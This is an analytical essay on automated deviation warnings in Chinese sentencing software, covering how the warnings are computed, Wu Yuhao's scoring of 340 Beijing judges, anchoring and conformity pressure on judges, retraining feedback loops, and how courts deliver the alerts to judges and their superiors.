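# Automated consistency warnings and the pressure on human overseers to conform

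## What a consistency warning is and how it could weaken oversight

A judge drafts an 18-month sentence for a man guilty of fraud. Court software compares the draft with past judgments in similar cases, predicts a sentence of 36 months, and shows the judge a warning before the court issues the judgment. The judge can leave the sentence alone, raise it, or write an explanation of why this case differs. The warning shows only how far the draft is from past practice, not that 18 months is unlawful or mistaken.

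A consistency warning is an automated message that a decision differs markedly from the usual outcome in similar cases. The 36 months is the typical outcome, the result one would expect from past decisions or from a model trained on them. The past cases behind that figure are the reference group, and the threshold is how far a decision must be from the typical outcome for the software to send a warning. The draft of 18 months is a departure, a term that applies whether the decision is right or wrong.

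Chinese courts call these messages deviation warnings and have tried several forms. Li Lin and Tian He's report on the digitisation of Chinese courts, *中国法院信息化发展报告* (李 and 田, 2017), describes a warning that reminds the judge to double-check. The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) describes one that requires the judge to explain the deviation. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, by Meng Yu and Guodong Du in The Diplomat, describes one that goes to the judge's superiors. The same tool could monitor doctors, benefits officers or people employed to check an AI system's output. The last use matters because the European Union's AI Act, like much other AI policy, relies on human overseers as a safeguard, and an overseer who never disagrees with the system adds little protection.

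### How it differs from other aids

A consistency warning comes after the judge has reached a view, whereas a recommendation comes before. If the software had shown the judge the 36-month figure before drafting began, that would have been a recommendation, and the judge would have settled on a figure after seeing the software's answer. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a warning that displays the 36-month figure also suggests an answer. The legal scholar Jiajun Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that some Chinese platforms propose corrections automatically.

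A risk score is a forecast about a person, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend within two years. A consistency warning is about the judge's decision and, by implication, the judge, and contains no such forecast.

An error alarm reports a breach of a rule, such as a sentence above the legal maximum, and the rule settles whether there is an error. Hospital software shows how easily people confuse error alarms with consistency warnings. A rule-based check on prescriptions catches a dose above a fixed limit. Anomaly detection software, as *Better medicine through machine learning* explains, builds a model of what is likely from historical data, then flags an order that is very improbable for a patient with those characteristics. The products are called medication-error alerts, but the software measures rarity, which can be good evidence of a mistake but doesn't prove one.

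### Why institutions want consistency, and why they also want independence

Consistency matters in sentencing because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. Criminal codes often leave a wide gap between the lowest and highest sentence for an offence, which lets judges sentence similar cases differently. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (Wu Yuhao 吴雨豪, 2021), a study of the limits of sentencing discretion, analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge accounted for 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice, but a small number departed far from it, a few of them for several kinds of offence.

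Wu proposes that courts respect the discretion of judges whose sentencing is close to the collective practice and focus on correcting outliers. That seems a sensible use of the data, but the finding concerns habits over many cases, while a consistency warning usually concerns one. Unusual facts can easily explain a single lenient sentence, but they are a poor explanation for leniency across hundreds of cases, unless the court assigns that judge the unusual ones.

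Consistency warnings also have more practical motives. Li and Tian point out that a judge can know only a limited number of cases, so nobody can treat like cases alike across a whole country from memory. Consistency also gives managers something to supervise, and the demand for warnings grew partly out of a reform meant to give judges more freedom. Yu and Du recount that China's Supreme People's Court ended a system in which superiors approved judgments in advance, because it exposed judges to improper interference. The court then worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently, and turned to comparison with similar cases as a substitute for advance approval.

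Institutions also need people who will depart from the usual decision when the case calls for it. Independent oversight is review by a person who forms a judgment from the case itself and can act on it when it conflicts with the system or the majority. The clearest reason to want it is that some cases are unusual. Suppose the man in the fraud case had repaid every victim before anyone reported him, but the court's database had no field for early repayment. The software would match him with fraudsters who kept the money, while the judge could see from the file that he had repaid it.

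Standards also change. A reference group from the past ten years reflects the views of that period, so when a legislature or a higher court becomes more lenient on an offence, the first judges to follow will look like outliers. If warnings lead those judges to return to the old sentencing level, their judgments enter the database as further support for it.

The majority can also share an error. If most judges have been sentencing some group of defendants too harshly, the typical sentence is too harsh as well, and the warning goes to the judge who avoids the mistake. Agreement is the strongest evidence when people reach it independently. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, produce a majority that is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though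 every vote is unanimous. A tool that produces agreement therefore makes later agreement less informative, including the agreement the tool relies on.

Wang Yijue argues in 王 (2025), *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, that even if sentencing software accurately predicts the sentence judges would usually give, that sentence may not be just, and that the pursuit of precision can erode the flexibility experienced judges had.

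### Does it help that the warning comes afterwards?

European law takes a fairly relaxed view of such tools. *Recital 53* of the AI Act gives the example of software that checks, after the event, whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The recital treats the risk as lower because a person has finished the assessment before the check runs, and the result is not supposed to change that assessment without proper human review. A tool of this kind can escape the heavier duties that the Act places on high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and recruitment.

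The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. The person must finish the assessment first. The software may then compare the decision with earlier ones but may not propose a new assessment. Any later review must be meaningful and consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the flag. A provider also loses the exemption if the system profiles the people it checks, for instance by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics.

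The 18-month draft would fit these conditions badly. The case is still live, whereas the European Commission's favourable example is a quality check on past eligibility decisions that proposes no outcomes in live cases and plays no part in staff appraisals. A further difficulty might remain even with better drafting. The Commission wants the software to provide information about the discrepancy, because a flag alone gives a reviewer nothing to review. In sentencing, the obvious information to provide is the number 36, and seeing it may influence how the judge reconsiders the original 18.

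### From warning to changed decision

Say the judge raises the sentence to 30 months. The judge could have done so for several reasons, and the court's records might look the same in every case.

The warning may have given the judge new information. Perhaps it linked to recent higher court judgments that the judge had not seen, and the judge read them and concluded that 18 months was too low. Designers of such tools hope for this outcome, which improves the decision without weakening the judge's independence.

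Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgments to move toward a number they have already seen. The judge may reconsider the whole case in good faith and still end up nearer to 36 because it was on the screen, even if no new argument about the defendant has come up.

Automation bias means following an automated aid when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not report it. In the fraud case, the judge follows the warning even though the repayment receipts are in the file. The second kind of error can occur when a sentence of 36 months for a man who deserved 18 triggers no warning, and a busy judge mistakes that for approval.

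The distinction between informational and normative conformity goes back to the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational conformity is moving towards others because one takes their agreement as evidence that they are right. Normative conformity is moving towards others to avoid disapproval or other costs of standing apart. The two usually occur together, but Deutsch and Gerard noted that a person can go along with others' expectations while disbelieving what he or she says. For example, a judge may follow colleagues because so many of them can hardly all be wrong, which is a response to evidence and possibly quite reasonable, or only to avoid being the odd one out, which is unrelated to any evidence about the defendant.

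A judge who departs from the norm may also have to spend time writing an explanation and even longer discussing it with the head of the division, and a string of warnings could affect the judge's appraisal. A judge who is certain that 18 months is right, and who does not care what colleagues think, may still decide that one case is not worth the trouble. Fan Chuanming argues in *被敞视的法官* (樊 2025) that digital supervision leaves a visible trace of judges' conduct throughout a trial, and that appraisal adds pressure to standardise. These formal consequences overlap with normative conformity, but they are worth treating separately because a court can change them by changing its own rules, whereas it cannot order colleagues to stop disapproving.

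The other routes also need different remedies. Removing the number 36 from the message should weaken anchoring, but it would not address appraisal by superiors. Withholding the judge's name from those superiors would help with that, though the judge would still see the number.

### When a fall in departures is a harm

If a court installs warnings and departures fall by half, the drop alone doesn't show whether the warnings worked or undermined independent judgment. The warnings do harm only if they lead people to abandon correct departures. In the fraud case, if we assume for now that either 18 or 36 months is the right sentence, there are four possibilities.

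| | The judge keeps 18 months | The judge drops it for 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months is right | A correct departure survives the warning | Harm: the defendant serves 18 months too many |
| 18 months is wrong | The error stands despite the warning | The warning has led to a correction |

Suppose two courts each have 100 departures that set off warnings, 60 of them wrong and 40 right. Judges in the first court drop 45 of the wrong departures and 5 of the right ones, while judges in the second drop 20 wrong ones and 30 right ones. Both courts record the same fall, from 100 departures to 50, but correct outcomes rise from 40 to 80 in the first court and fall from 40 to 30 in the second. If judges drop *w* wrong departures and *r* right ones, the court's statistics record a fall of *w* + *r* departures, while the number of correct outcomes changes by *w* − *r*. Even in the first court,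 five defendants are worse served than they would have been without the warnings.

Real sentencing is more complicated, because both figures can be wrong and judges can move part of the way. If the right sentence is 24 months, a judge who goes from 18 to 30 is still off by six months, but now the sentence is too long instead of too short. The test is then whether the final sentence is closer to the right one than the draft was.

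All of this needs a standard of correctness from outside the reference group, and medicine has come closer to one than the courts have. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013), Hauskrecht and colleagues used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients to flag treatment decisions that were unusual compared with past care, and asked a panel of experts to judge 222 of the alerts. The results supported their hypothesis that unusual decisions may be errors and are worth an alert. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, lists three evaluations of software that flags atypical prescribing, in which 76.2%, 79.7% and 85% of the alerts were clinically valid. The remaining 15% to 24% were not, so a prescriber who obeyed every alert would presumably have changed some sound orders. These figures help fill in the table's rows, which separate right from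 wrong departures, but not its columns, because they do not show what prescribers did after an alert.

In sentencing, an appeal court can offer the outside standard only if its judges form their own view of the case. If they consult the same database, their agreement with the typical outcome adds no new evidence.

The harm may not appear in court records. After a few warnings, a judge may learn roughly where the threshold is and impose a 30-month sentence from the start in a case that deserves 18. The system then logs no departure and sends no warning, so a study that starts from the warnings will miss the case.

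## How software decides that a decision is unusual

To send a warning in the fraud case, the software needed the figure of 36 months and a rule that treats a gap of 18 months as too large. To get them, its developers choose a reference group, extract the facts of each case from court documents, predict the typical outcome from those facts, measure the gap between the prediction and the judge's decision, and apply a threshold. Every step involves choices that the judge will not see in the warning, and a different choice can make the same sentence look ordinary.

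### From case file to predicted sentence

A reference group drawn from the whole country supplies the most cases, but it mixes courts that work under different rules. Wu used only Beijing's basic-level courts, the lowest tier, because Chinese localities add their own sentencing rules to the national guidelines. A judge who follows strict local rules would look harsh compared with the rest of the country without having exercised any personal discretion. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a paper on predicting judgments, describes a measure of inconsistency that uses such regional differences. The method trains separate models on criminal judgments from different regions, and each model picks up the habits and biases of its own region's judges. A sentence can then be close to the typical outcome in one model and far from it in another.

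Even within one offence, few cases share all their relevant facts. In *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, a study of predicting sentences from judges' collective experience, Bai Jianjun (2016) calculated that the statutory sentencing factors for traffic offences could combine in more than 200,000 ways. A sample of some 140,000 cases contained over 8,000 of these combinations, an average of about 17 cases per combination and presumably far fewer for the rare ones. Software therefore can't rely on finding identical past cases, so it usually estimates the effect of each factor separately and adds the effects together.

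The software needs the facts of a case as data, and it can only use what somebody wrote down and somebody else decided to code. Wu's program extracted details from published judgments, such as whether a thief entered a home or carried a weapon, whether the defendant confessed, and whether the victim forgave the offence. It coded the amount stolen as one of three legal bands, so the model treats two thefts at opposite ends of a band as the same amount. It also coded compensation, so it would register the repayment in the fraud case, but not that the man repaid everyone before anybody had reported him.

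The simplest prediction comes from a regression, which estimates how many months each factor adds to or removes from a sentence on average. For a driver who fled the scene, bore full responsibility and killed one person, Bai's model predicts 1,036 days in prison. Actual sentences for that combination were as short as 510 days and as long as 1,530, a wide range that a single typical figure does not show. Bai raised what the study calls the certainty of sentencing from 30.5% to 51.1% by narrowing the discretion attached to each factor, and then to 73.4% by limiting the scatter of the sample. Both steps remove variation that is still present in the new cases a court receives.

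Developers also cannot use the midpoint of the statutory range instead of the data. In an earlier study, *裸刑均值的意义* (2010), Bai Jianjun examined more than 70,000 sentences from 77 courts and found that judges sentence well below that midpoint.

Many machine-learning models go straight from the text of a case to a number, and *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticises them for not fully following the logic of the sentencing guidelines. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, built a model for intentional injury that follows the legal steps in order. Leaving out random noise, it can be written as:

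sentence = limit [ (*a* + *bx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *dx*₃ + *ex*₄) × (1 + *p*₁*z*₁)(1 + *p*₂*z*₂)… × (1 + *q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *η*) ]

*a* is the legal starting point, and the four *x* terms count victims with slight, minor, serious and fatal injuries. The *z* terms are factors that come first under the law, and the *v* terms are the remaining factors, such as a confession. "Limit" keeps the result between the statutory minimum and maximum. With invented weights, a starting point of 36 months plus 6 for another victim gives 42 months. A factor that reduces this by 20% brings it to 33.6 months, and a further 10% reduction for a confession brings it to about 30.

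The term *η* stands for every other influence on the sentence, but it has no separate value for each defendant, so anything specific to one case ends up in the random noise. A good reason that nobody recorded in the data and a judge's whim therefore look alike in the model, and both can produce a warning.

Newer software classifies a sentence without predicting a number. Jing and Wang (2026), in *A Sentencing Normativity Prediction Method Based on Multi-Source Knowledge Aggregation*, use a large language model to turn each case into a network of linked facts, find similar cases from those networks, and combine them with the text of the criminal law. The system then labels a sentence too light, reasonable or too heavy. It outperformed the models they compared it with, and both the law and the similar cases contributed to its performance. Such a system still has a threshold, but it is implicit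 in the labelled training examples, which makes it harder to inspect than a figure in months.

Software that does calculate a gap needs to put every punishment on one scale. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in language models' sentencing, follows an earlier Chinese convention that counts life imprisonment and a suspended death sentence as 400 months and immediate execution as 600. Two months of public surveillance, a punishment served in the community, count as one month in prison. Nobody can measure whether execution is 200 months worse than life imprisonment, but the number chosen affects which sentences for the most serious crimes cross a threshold.

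As Wang Yijue points out, a deviation alert compares only final sentences. It can't show whether a gap between them arose because the judge took a different view of the seriousness of the offence or of the risk that the defendant would reoffend.

### Scoring 340 Beijing judges

Wu's study is the clearest published account of how to turn court judgments into a list of outliers. Its sample covers 47,655 cases involving five common offences between 2014 and 2020, counting each defendant separately and including only those who received a fixed prison term. A program took the name of the sole or presiding judge from the end of each judgment and identified 340 judges.

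Wu first asked how much of the variation in sentences depends on which judge hears the case. A multilevel model splits the variance, a measure of spread, into differences between judges and differences between cases heard by the same judge. The judge's share is the variance between judges divided by the total variance. For theft this is 18.08 / (18.08 + 214.20), or about 7.8%.

| Offence | Cases | Judges | Share of variance due to the judge | Judges at least 1 standard deviation from the mean | Judges at least 2 standard deviations from the mean |
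|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 23,300 | 275 | 7.8% | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6,300 | 231 | 6.1% | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 12,835 | 262 | 11.3% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 1,763 | 156 | 7.0% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Traffic offences | 3,457 | 216 | 5.3% | 23.2% | 6.9% |

Wu suggests that intentional injury ranks highest because these cases depend so much on factors with no objective measure, such as provocation, family quarrels and the victim's own fault. In theft and fraud, the amount of money leaves less to the judge's discretion.

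These percentages are shares of the variance in sentences, not of sentence length. Wu's illustration of a 10% share, a defendant facing about three years whose sentence might vary by some four months depending on the judge, confuses the two. The square root of the between-judge variance is a better guide to how much sentences differ between judges. For theft it is about 4.3 months, so a judge who is one standard deviation harsher than average gives roughly four months more. For fraud it is about 11 months.

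The shares may also be somewhat too high. Wu describes controlling for the facts of the case when scoring individual judges, but not when splitting the variance. If some judges receive more serious thefts, part of the 7.8% reflects their caseload. Chinese courts are supposed to assign most cases at random, which reduces this problem, though Wu accepts that judges' caseloads still differ.

To score the judges, Wu ran a regression that includes both the facts and the judge:

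sentence in months = *α*₀ + *α*₁(fact 1) + *α*₂(fact 2) + … + *β*₁(judge 1) + *β*₂(judge 2) + …

The program searches for a baseline judge whose sentences match the collective mean after adjusting for the facts, and compares every other judge with that baseline. If *β*₁ is 3, judge 1 gives three months more than the collective mean in cases with the same recorded facts.

Three months may be a lot or very little, depending on how much judges differ. Suppose a judge averages 4 years for cases where the mean is 3. If the standard deviation among judges is 0.4 years, almost everybody is close to 3 and this judge stands out. If it is 1.2 years, many colleagues are further away. The *z*-score expresses this by dividing the judge's distance from the mean by the standard deviation:

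*z* = (4 − 3) / 0.4 = 2.5, or *z* = (4 − 3) / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

With a threshold of 2, the software flags the judge in the first situation but not in the second. Because *z*-scores have no units, Wu could also compare a judge's record in theft with that judge's record in robbery, where sentences are much longer.

With the threshold set at one standard deviation, 22% to 28% of judges cross it, depending on the offence. At two standard deviations, 6% to 9% do. For theft, the number of judges falls from 65 to 20. Wu acknowledges that statistics can't settle which threshold to use. A court will choose the lower one if it wants to restrict judges' discretion and the higher one if it wants to protect it. Harsh outliers outnumbered lenient ones for every offence at both thresholds.

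Wu is more concerned about judges who stand out in several offences, since a judge who stands out in only one may read a particular factor differently. With the threshold at one standard deviation, 130 of the 340 judges were outliers in exactly one offence, 73 in two or more, 15 in three or more and 5 in four or more. Some of those 73 had no general leaning. Only 27 judges were harsh in at least two offences and 22 lenient in at least two, so at least 24 were harsh in one and lenient in another.

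The same figures mean that 203 judges, or 60%, were outliers for at least one offence. A single flag at one standard deviation is weak evidence about a judge, partly because chance alone would flag roughly as many. The average judge in the sample handled 3.4 of the five offences, and around a quarter of judges were outliers in each, so random flags would reach about 60% of judges at least once. Small caseloads also make the scores imprecise. Judges had an average of 85 theft cases each but only 11 robberies, and one judge's robbery sentences typically vary by 37 months around that judge's own average. An average of 11 such sentences has a random error of about 11 months (37 / √11), which is as large as the real differences between judges. Controlling for the facts would reduce the error, but it is unclear by how much, and Wu gives no margins of error for individual scores.

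Wu proposes that supervisors treat a flag as the start of an inquiry and use interviews to find out the cause, rather than act on the scores alone. Other panel members, superiors and the court's adjudication committee can all influence a sentence that the program attributes to the presiding judge. Judgments also omit some of the facts, and courts may publish them selectively. Wu also proposes that judges know about the monitoring and be able to challenge it.

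### A threshold that always finds outliers

Suppose the scheme works, and every judge moves halfway towards the mean. If *m* is the mean, *s* the standard deviation and *x* a judge's old average, the new average is *m* + (*x* − *m*)/2. The mean stays where it was, while every gap halves and the standard deviation halves with it:

new *z* = ((*x* − *m*)/2) / (*s*/2) = (*x* − *m*)/*s* = old *z*

The judge who averaged 4 years now averages 3.5, the standard deviation has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, and *z* is still 2.5. Sentencing has become twice as consistent, but the software flags the same judges. After another round, it would flag this judge for being three months from the mean.

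If only the outliers change, the software flags other judges instead. Suppose judges' averages follow a normal curve and everyone more than two standard deviations from the mean moves to the mean. The standard deviation then falls by about 14%, and the threshold tightens with it. About 4% of judges now fall outside the threshold, though their own averages haven't changed.

With a relative threshold, warnings therefore won't necessarily disappear as judges become more consistent, and a steady flow of them doesn't prove that a problem persists. One remedy is to keep using the original standard deviation of 0.4 years. The judge who has moved to 3.5 years then has a *z*-score of 1.25 and no longer triggers a warning. A fixed number of months would also work, but the court would need a different number for each offence. In the Beijing data, the spread between judges was about 3 months for traffic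 offences and 11 for fraud.

### From a judge's average to a single sentence

Wu's scheme, a research proposal, scores judges on their averages. Live warnings concern single cases, which vary far more than averages do, so a threshold suited to one would be badly wrong for the other. In the theft data, a judge whose average was 10 months above the mean would be more than two standard deviations out, while a single sentence 10 months above the mean would be unremarkable, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

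*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, a study that cites the idea of comparing judges with their collective experience, works from single cases. Its researchers took 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 offences, and trained four kinds of neural network to predict the sentence from the text. They then calculated the gap between the predicted and the actual sentence in each case. To find the offences most prone to deviations, they devised a heterogeneity index:

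heterogeneity index = median absolute gap / median sentence

If the typical gap for an offence is 6 months and the median sentence is 24 months, the index is 0.25. The same gap with a median sentence of 60 months gives 0.1. Dividing by the median keeps serious offences from dominating the list merely because their sentences are long. The three offences with the highest index were producing or distributing obscene materials for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds.

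A high index may mean that judges disagree about the offence, as the researchers suspect, that sentences depend on facts the text leaves out, or that the model predicts them poorly. For misappropriation, the researchers ran a regression. Larger sums led to longer sentences and confessions to shorter ones, as expected, but the coefficient for using the money in business was anomalous, and they considered this a possible source of the deviations. Legal experts also examined two of the deviating cases, which can show that the method sometimes finds a questionable sentence but not how often the method is wrong.

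Another problem is that the networks predict the sentence partly from the judge's own justification of it. They received the facts as the court found them and the passage headed "considered by the court", in which a Chinese judge sets out the legal reasoning and usually the aggravating and mitigating factors. If a judge wrongly rejects a defendant's claim to have surrendered voluntarily and explains the rejection in that passage, the prediction will tend to rise along with the sentence, and the gap between them will stay small. The software is therefore least likely to flag an error that the judge has already written into the reasons. The passage also doesn't exist until the judge has drafted the judgment, so a tool that runs earlier would have to do without it and would presumably predict less well.

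### Whether two cases are ever the same

All these methods assume that past cases are comparable to the present one. In China, the dispute over this assumption centers on the slogan *tong an tong pan*, "same case, same judgment".

In *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, a critical examination of the slogan "same case, same judgment", Zhou Shaohua (2020) argues that no two criminal cases are strictly the same. They would have to match in the nature and circumstances of the offence, the circumstances of the offender, and every other factor relevant to the sentence. One legally significant difference makes them different cases, however many points they share, and closer examination reveals more differences.

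Zhou Shaohua also argues that the facts of cases can't simply be compared, because they depend on how a judge interprets the evidence. If a driver stays at the scene of an accident but does nothing for the victim, some judges would call that flight and others wouldn't, so two judges with the same evidence could record different facts. Cases that look alike can also differ in law. After a deadly mine accident in Pingdingshan, Henan province, most people expected the defendants to be charged with causing an accident at work. The court instead convicted them of endangering public safety, because the evidence showed that they had at least accepted the danger.

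Zhou Shaohua wants to replace "same case, same judgment" with "similar cases, similar judgments", and to separate differences that a judge can justify from those without a reason, so judges still could not do as they please. On this view, a sentence should be assessed by the judge's reasons rather than by how much it differs from other sentences. The national guideline allows a starting point anywhere between three and five years for seriously injuring one person, and Zhou Shaohua sees no way to say in the abstract whether three and a half years or four and a half is better.

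Li Rong and Hu Ze'en (2025), in *量刑同案同判的超规范性认识及其实践指向*, defend a stricter idea of consistent sentencing. They argue that judges must apply the same article of the criminal code, stay within its limits, and also give a sentence within a reasonable range for similar cases. In their view, detailed guidelines make sentencing mechanical and loose ones don't restrain arbitrary judges, but data on similar cases can provide a flexible standard that others can check.

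The two positions are closer than they look, since both accept similarity and a range. Zhou Shaohua's argument is weak against a system that flags only extreme sentences, because small differences between cases can't explain a very large gap. It is much stronger against a narrow threshold. The guideline's starting points for serious injury extend 12 months either side of the midpoint, so software that flagged any starting point more than six months from the midpoint would warn against choices that the guideline expressly permits.

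In practice, matching can fail long before such fine distinctions matter. In *从经验理性到数字理性*, Xiao Kai, Ji Xiaotong and Niu Yuanhong (2024), three members of a Shanghai district court, describe problems with the data, information processing and algorithms of platforms that automatically show judges similar cases, but still recommend adding deviation warnings to them. It matters whether the matching is fixed before warnings are added, because a judge can read a list of badly matched cases and discard them, whereas a warning reduces the same cases to a single gap between them and the judge's decision.

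Other countries have given judges sentencing data without automated warnings. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, reviews sentencing information systems in countries including Canada, Australia, Japan and Ireland. A judge searches for the most similar past cases and can see the distribution of sentences and the facts behind them. The judge decides which cases are comparable, and software doesn't have to decide when a difference is too large.

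### Whether the usual sentence is the right one

Even if the software has matched the cases perfectly, it can establish only what judges usually do, whereas a warning suggests that this judge ought to do the same. Wu recognises this problem and offers two arguments for using collective experience as a standard.

One argument for comparing a judge's sentences with those of colleagues is that the law calls for similar sentences in similar cases from the same place and period. Distance from colleagues is therefore relevant even if nobody knows the ideal sentence. The other argument is that judges learn about local conditions from their daily work, and Chinese guidelines give them ranges so that they can respond to those conditions, as they are instructed to do. Wu gives the example of repeat offenders, for whom the guideline allows an increase of 10% to 40%. If public safety improves and most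 judges move towards 10%, their separate adjustments amount to a shared judgment about what current conditions require. A judge who stays at 40% breaks no rule but is out of step with colleagues, and Wu thinks a court should correct this.

This argument works for errors that differ from judge to judge, since these tend to cancel out in an average, but not for errors that judges share. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, argues that there is a shared error in Chinese sentencing. In principle, an offender's responsibility for the crime should set a ceiling on the sentence, but in practice judges keep adding time as aggravating factors accumulate. If Zhou is right, judges who respect the ceiling will look too lenient.

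Shared habits can also alter a rule without anyone intending it. *Digitalization of Precise Sentencing Recommendations for Mediate Bribery* analyses 293 judgments on bribery through an intermediary. It finds that collective preferences can make the same sentencing factor work differently depending on the sum involved, so that its effect partly departs from what it should be in theory. A model trained on these judgments would reproduce the habit as though it were the rule.

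Wang Yijue warns that an accurate prediction need not be just, and the same is true of consistent sentencing. An algorithm can bring judges closer to the usual sentence, but this is an improvement only if the usual sentence is close to the right one. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months, the typical one is 36, and judges range from 20 to 52. If warnings narrow the range to between 33 and 39, sentencing becomes far more consistent, but no judge gives the right sentence any more. Wang gives the example of England, where courts responded to the disorder of 2011 with sentences meant to deter others. A model trained on these judgments would apply the same emergency severity in ordinary times.

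Bias against particular groups enters the same way. Deleting a defendant's group from the data doesn't remove the bias, because employment and income can act as substitutes for the group. Language models trained on general text also have their own biases. *LLMs on Trial* tested how attributes of a case affected the sentences that several models gave. For Qwen2.5 72B, an older Chinese model, it reported bias on 11 of 25 substantive attributes and 21 of 40 procedural ones. Developers could instead build what Wang calls a normative algorithm, which weights each factor according to sentencing theory. This software would no longer report what judges usually do, and someone would have to defend the weights.

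### Retraining on decisions that warnings have shaped

Sentencing practices change over time, so developers need to update their models. Jin and colleagues designed a model that updates itself after each judgment by comparing the actual sentence with its prediction and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. If judges become more lenient, the model starts to predict shorter sentences.

This works as intended as long as judges decide independently of the predictions. Once the court uses the predictions for warnings, they partly determine the sentences that the model later learns from. Suppose the typical sentence is 36 months, but judges have come to believe that 24 is right. Without warnings they would impose 24, and a model retrained on the new judgments would soon predict 24. If warnings instead lead each judge to move from 24 toward the current prediction by a fraction *c* of the gap,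 and the court retrains the model every year on that year's judgments alone, the gap shrinks each year to *c* times its previous size.

If judges move halfway from their own view to the prediction, the predictions fall from 36 months to 30, then 27, then 25.5, so the warnings only delay the change. If judges move 90% of the way, the prediction is still about 31 months after five years. If they always comply, it stays at 36 months indefinitely, even though every judge thinks this is too harsh. Keeping older judgments in the reference group slows the change further. This effect follows from how such software learns, but no one has measured it in a court, and its size depends on how far judges actually give way.

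The loop would also make the software look more accurate than it is. Jin and colleagues measure accuracy as one minus the average gap between the predicted and actual sentences, as a proportion of the actual sentence. If judges independently impose 24 months and the model predicts 36, its accuracy is 50%. If the warning moves them to 30 months, its measured accuracy rises to 80%, although the prediction is still 12 months from the sentence they would have imposed without the warning.

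A court could largely avoid this by saving each judge's draft before the warning appears and training the model on those drafts. The drafts would also show how much warnings change sentences, which final judgments alone can't show. The safeguard is weaker if judges already take the warning threshold into account when they write their drafts.

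## How Chinese courts deliver the warnings, and to whom

What happens to the 18-month draft in the fraud case depends on which Chinese court the judge works in. "Smart court" is the official name for the programme of digitising courts and adding automated aids to trials, judgments and the supervision of judges. Local courts built many of the systems themselves, often with private companies. In *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, Papagianneas (2021) found that there is no standard model. The route below combines features of several systems, and a particular court may have only some of those features.

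### From search to warning

The judge may have to look at earlier cases before any warning appears. National rules that took effect on 31 July 2020 require a search for similar cases in four situations, according to a commentary by Wang Yan and Sun Muran of the law firm Han Kun. The judge must search if the case is going to a professional judges' meeting or to the adjudication committee, the court's senior decision-making body; if the law has no clear or settled rule on the point; if the court president or head of division asks for a search; or if there is some other need. The last category is open-ended, but an ordinary fraud case needn't fall into any of the four. In 2019, Beijing's high court had already required a search in all ordinary civil cases.

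The judge looks for judgments already in force that resemble the pending case in their basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. The search starts with the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court publishes, then moves to that court's other decisions, those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the court one level above the judge's own and of the judge's own court. The judge decides whether the cases are similar and is responsible for the accuracy of the search. If the search was compulsory, a report on the method, the results and the disputed issue goes into the case file.

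Judges have to follow guiding cases unless newer law contradicts them. They can consult other judgments but don't have to follow them. A long run of 36-month sentences for similar frauds therefore doesn't legally prevent a judge from giving 18 months.

Software automates part of this search. By the end of 2021, according to Fan, 3,256 courts had systems that could suggest similar cases, and 3,191 had systems that could help write the search report. These figures do not show how many judges used the systems.

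The software then compares the judge's document with similar cases and may send an alert. Fan writes that such alerts make supervision easier for court presidents and heads of division, whom the literature calls court leaders.

When an alert goes only to the judge, the judge may need only to take a second look, or may have to write the explanation that CGTN described. The platform may still keep a record of the alert, because many of these platforms log each step of a case.

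An alert can lead a court leader to intervene in a case. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) lists what national guidance from November 2021 allows leaders to do in supervised cases. They can read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to report on the case or to reconsider, or refer the case to a professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The judges' meeting gives only non-binding advice. A leader who disagrees with an 18-month sentence can't change it to 36 months directly, but has a large say in the career of the judge who is asked to reconsider.

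### Which warnings courts actually use

The table separates warnings by recipient and by how well the sources document their use.

| System | What sets off the warning | Who receives it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-deviation warning (Li and Tian) | A judgment or list of evidence that differs from similar cases | The judge | Official description of a working tool, with no count of courts |
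| "Abnormal judgment warning" (The Diplomat) | A judgment, usually a criminal sentence, that differs markedly from similar cases | The judge's superiors | Some courts had tried to develop it by 2019 |
| Yibin platform (Papagianneas) | A sensitive case or a procedural breach | Court leaders, and sometimes the court above | Introduced in the city's intermediate court and its district courts |
| Jiangxi platform (Papagianneas) | A sensitive, overdue or overturned case | Mainly court leaders | Introduced across the province, with uneven use |

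The evidence is weakest for the trial-deviation warning, which fits this subject best. Li and Tian describe it as already working and mention that courts in Zhejiang had built models from court data, but they don't give the number of warnings or an example of a judge who received one. The account in The Diplomat is more cautious. It reports that the tool was mainly for checking whether sentences were reasonable, and that companies and local courts were competing to sell their similar-case systems to other courts, which sounds more like competing pilots than a national practice.

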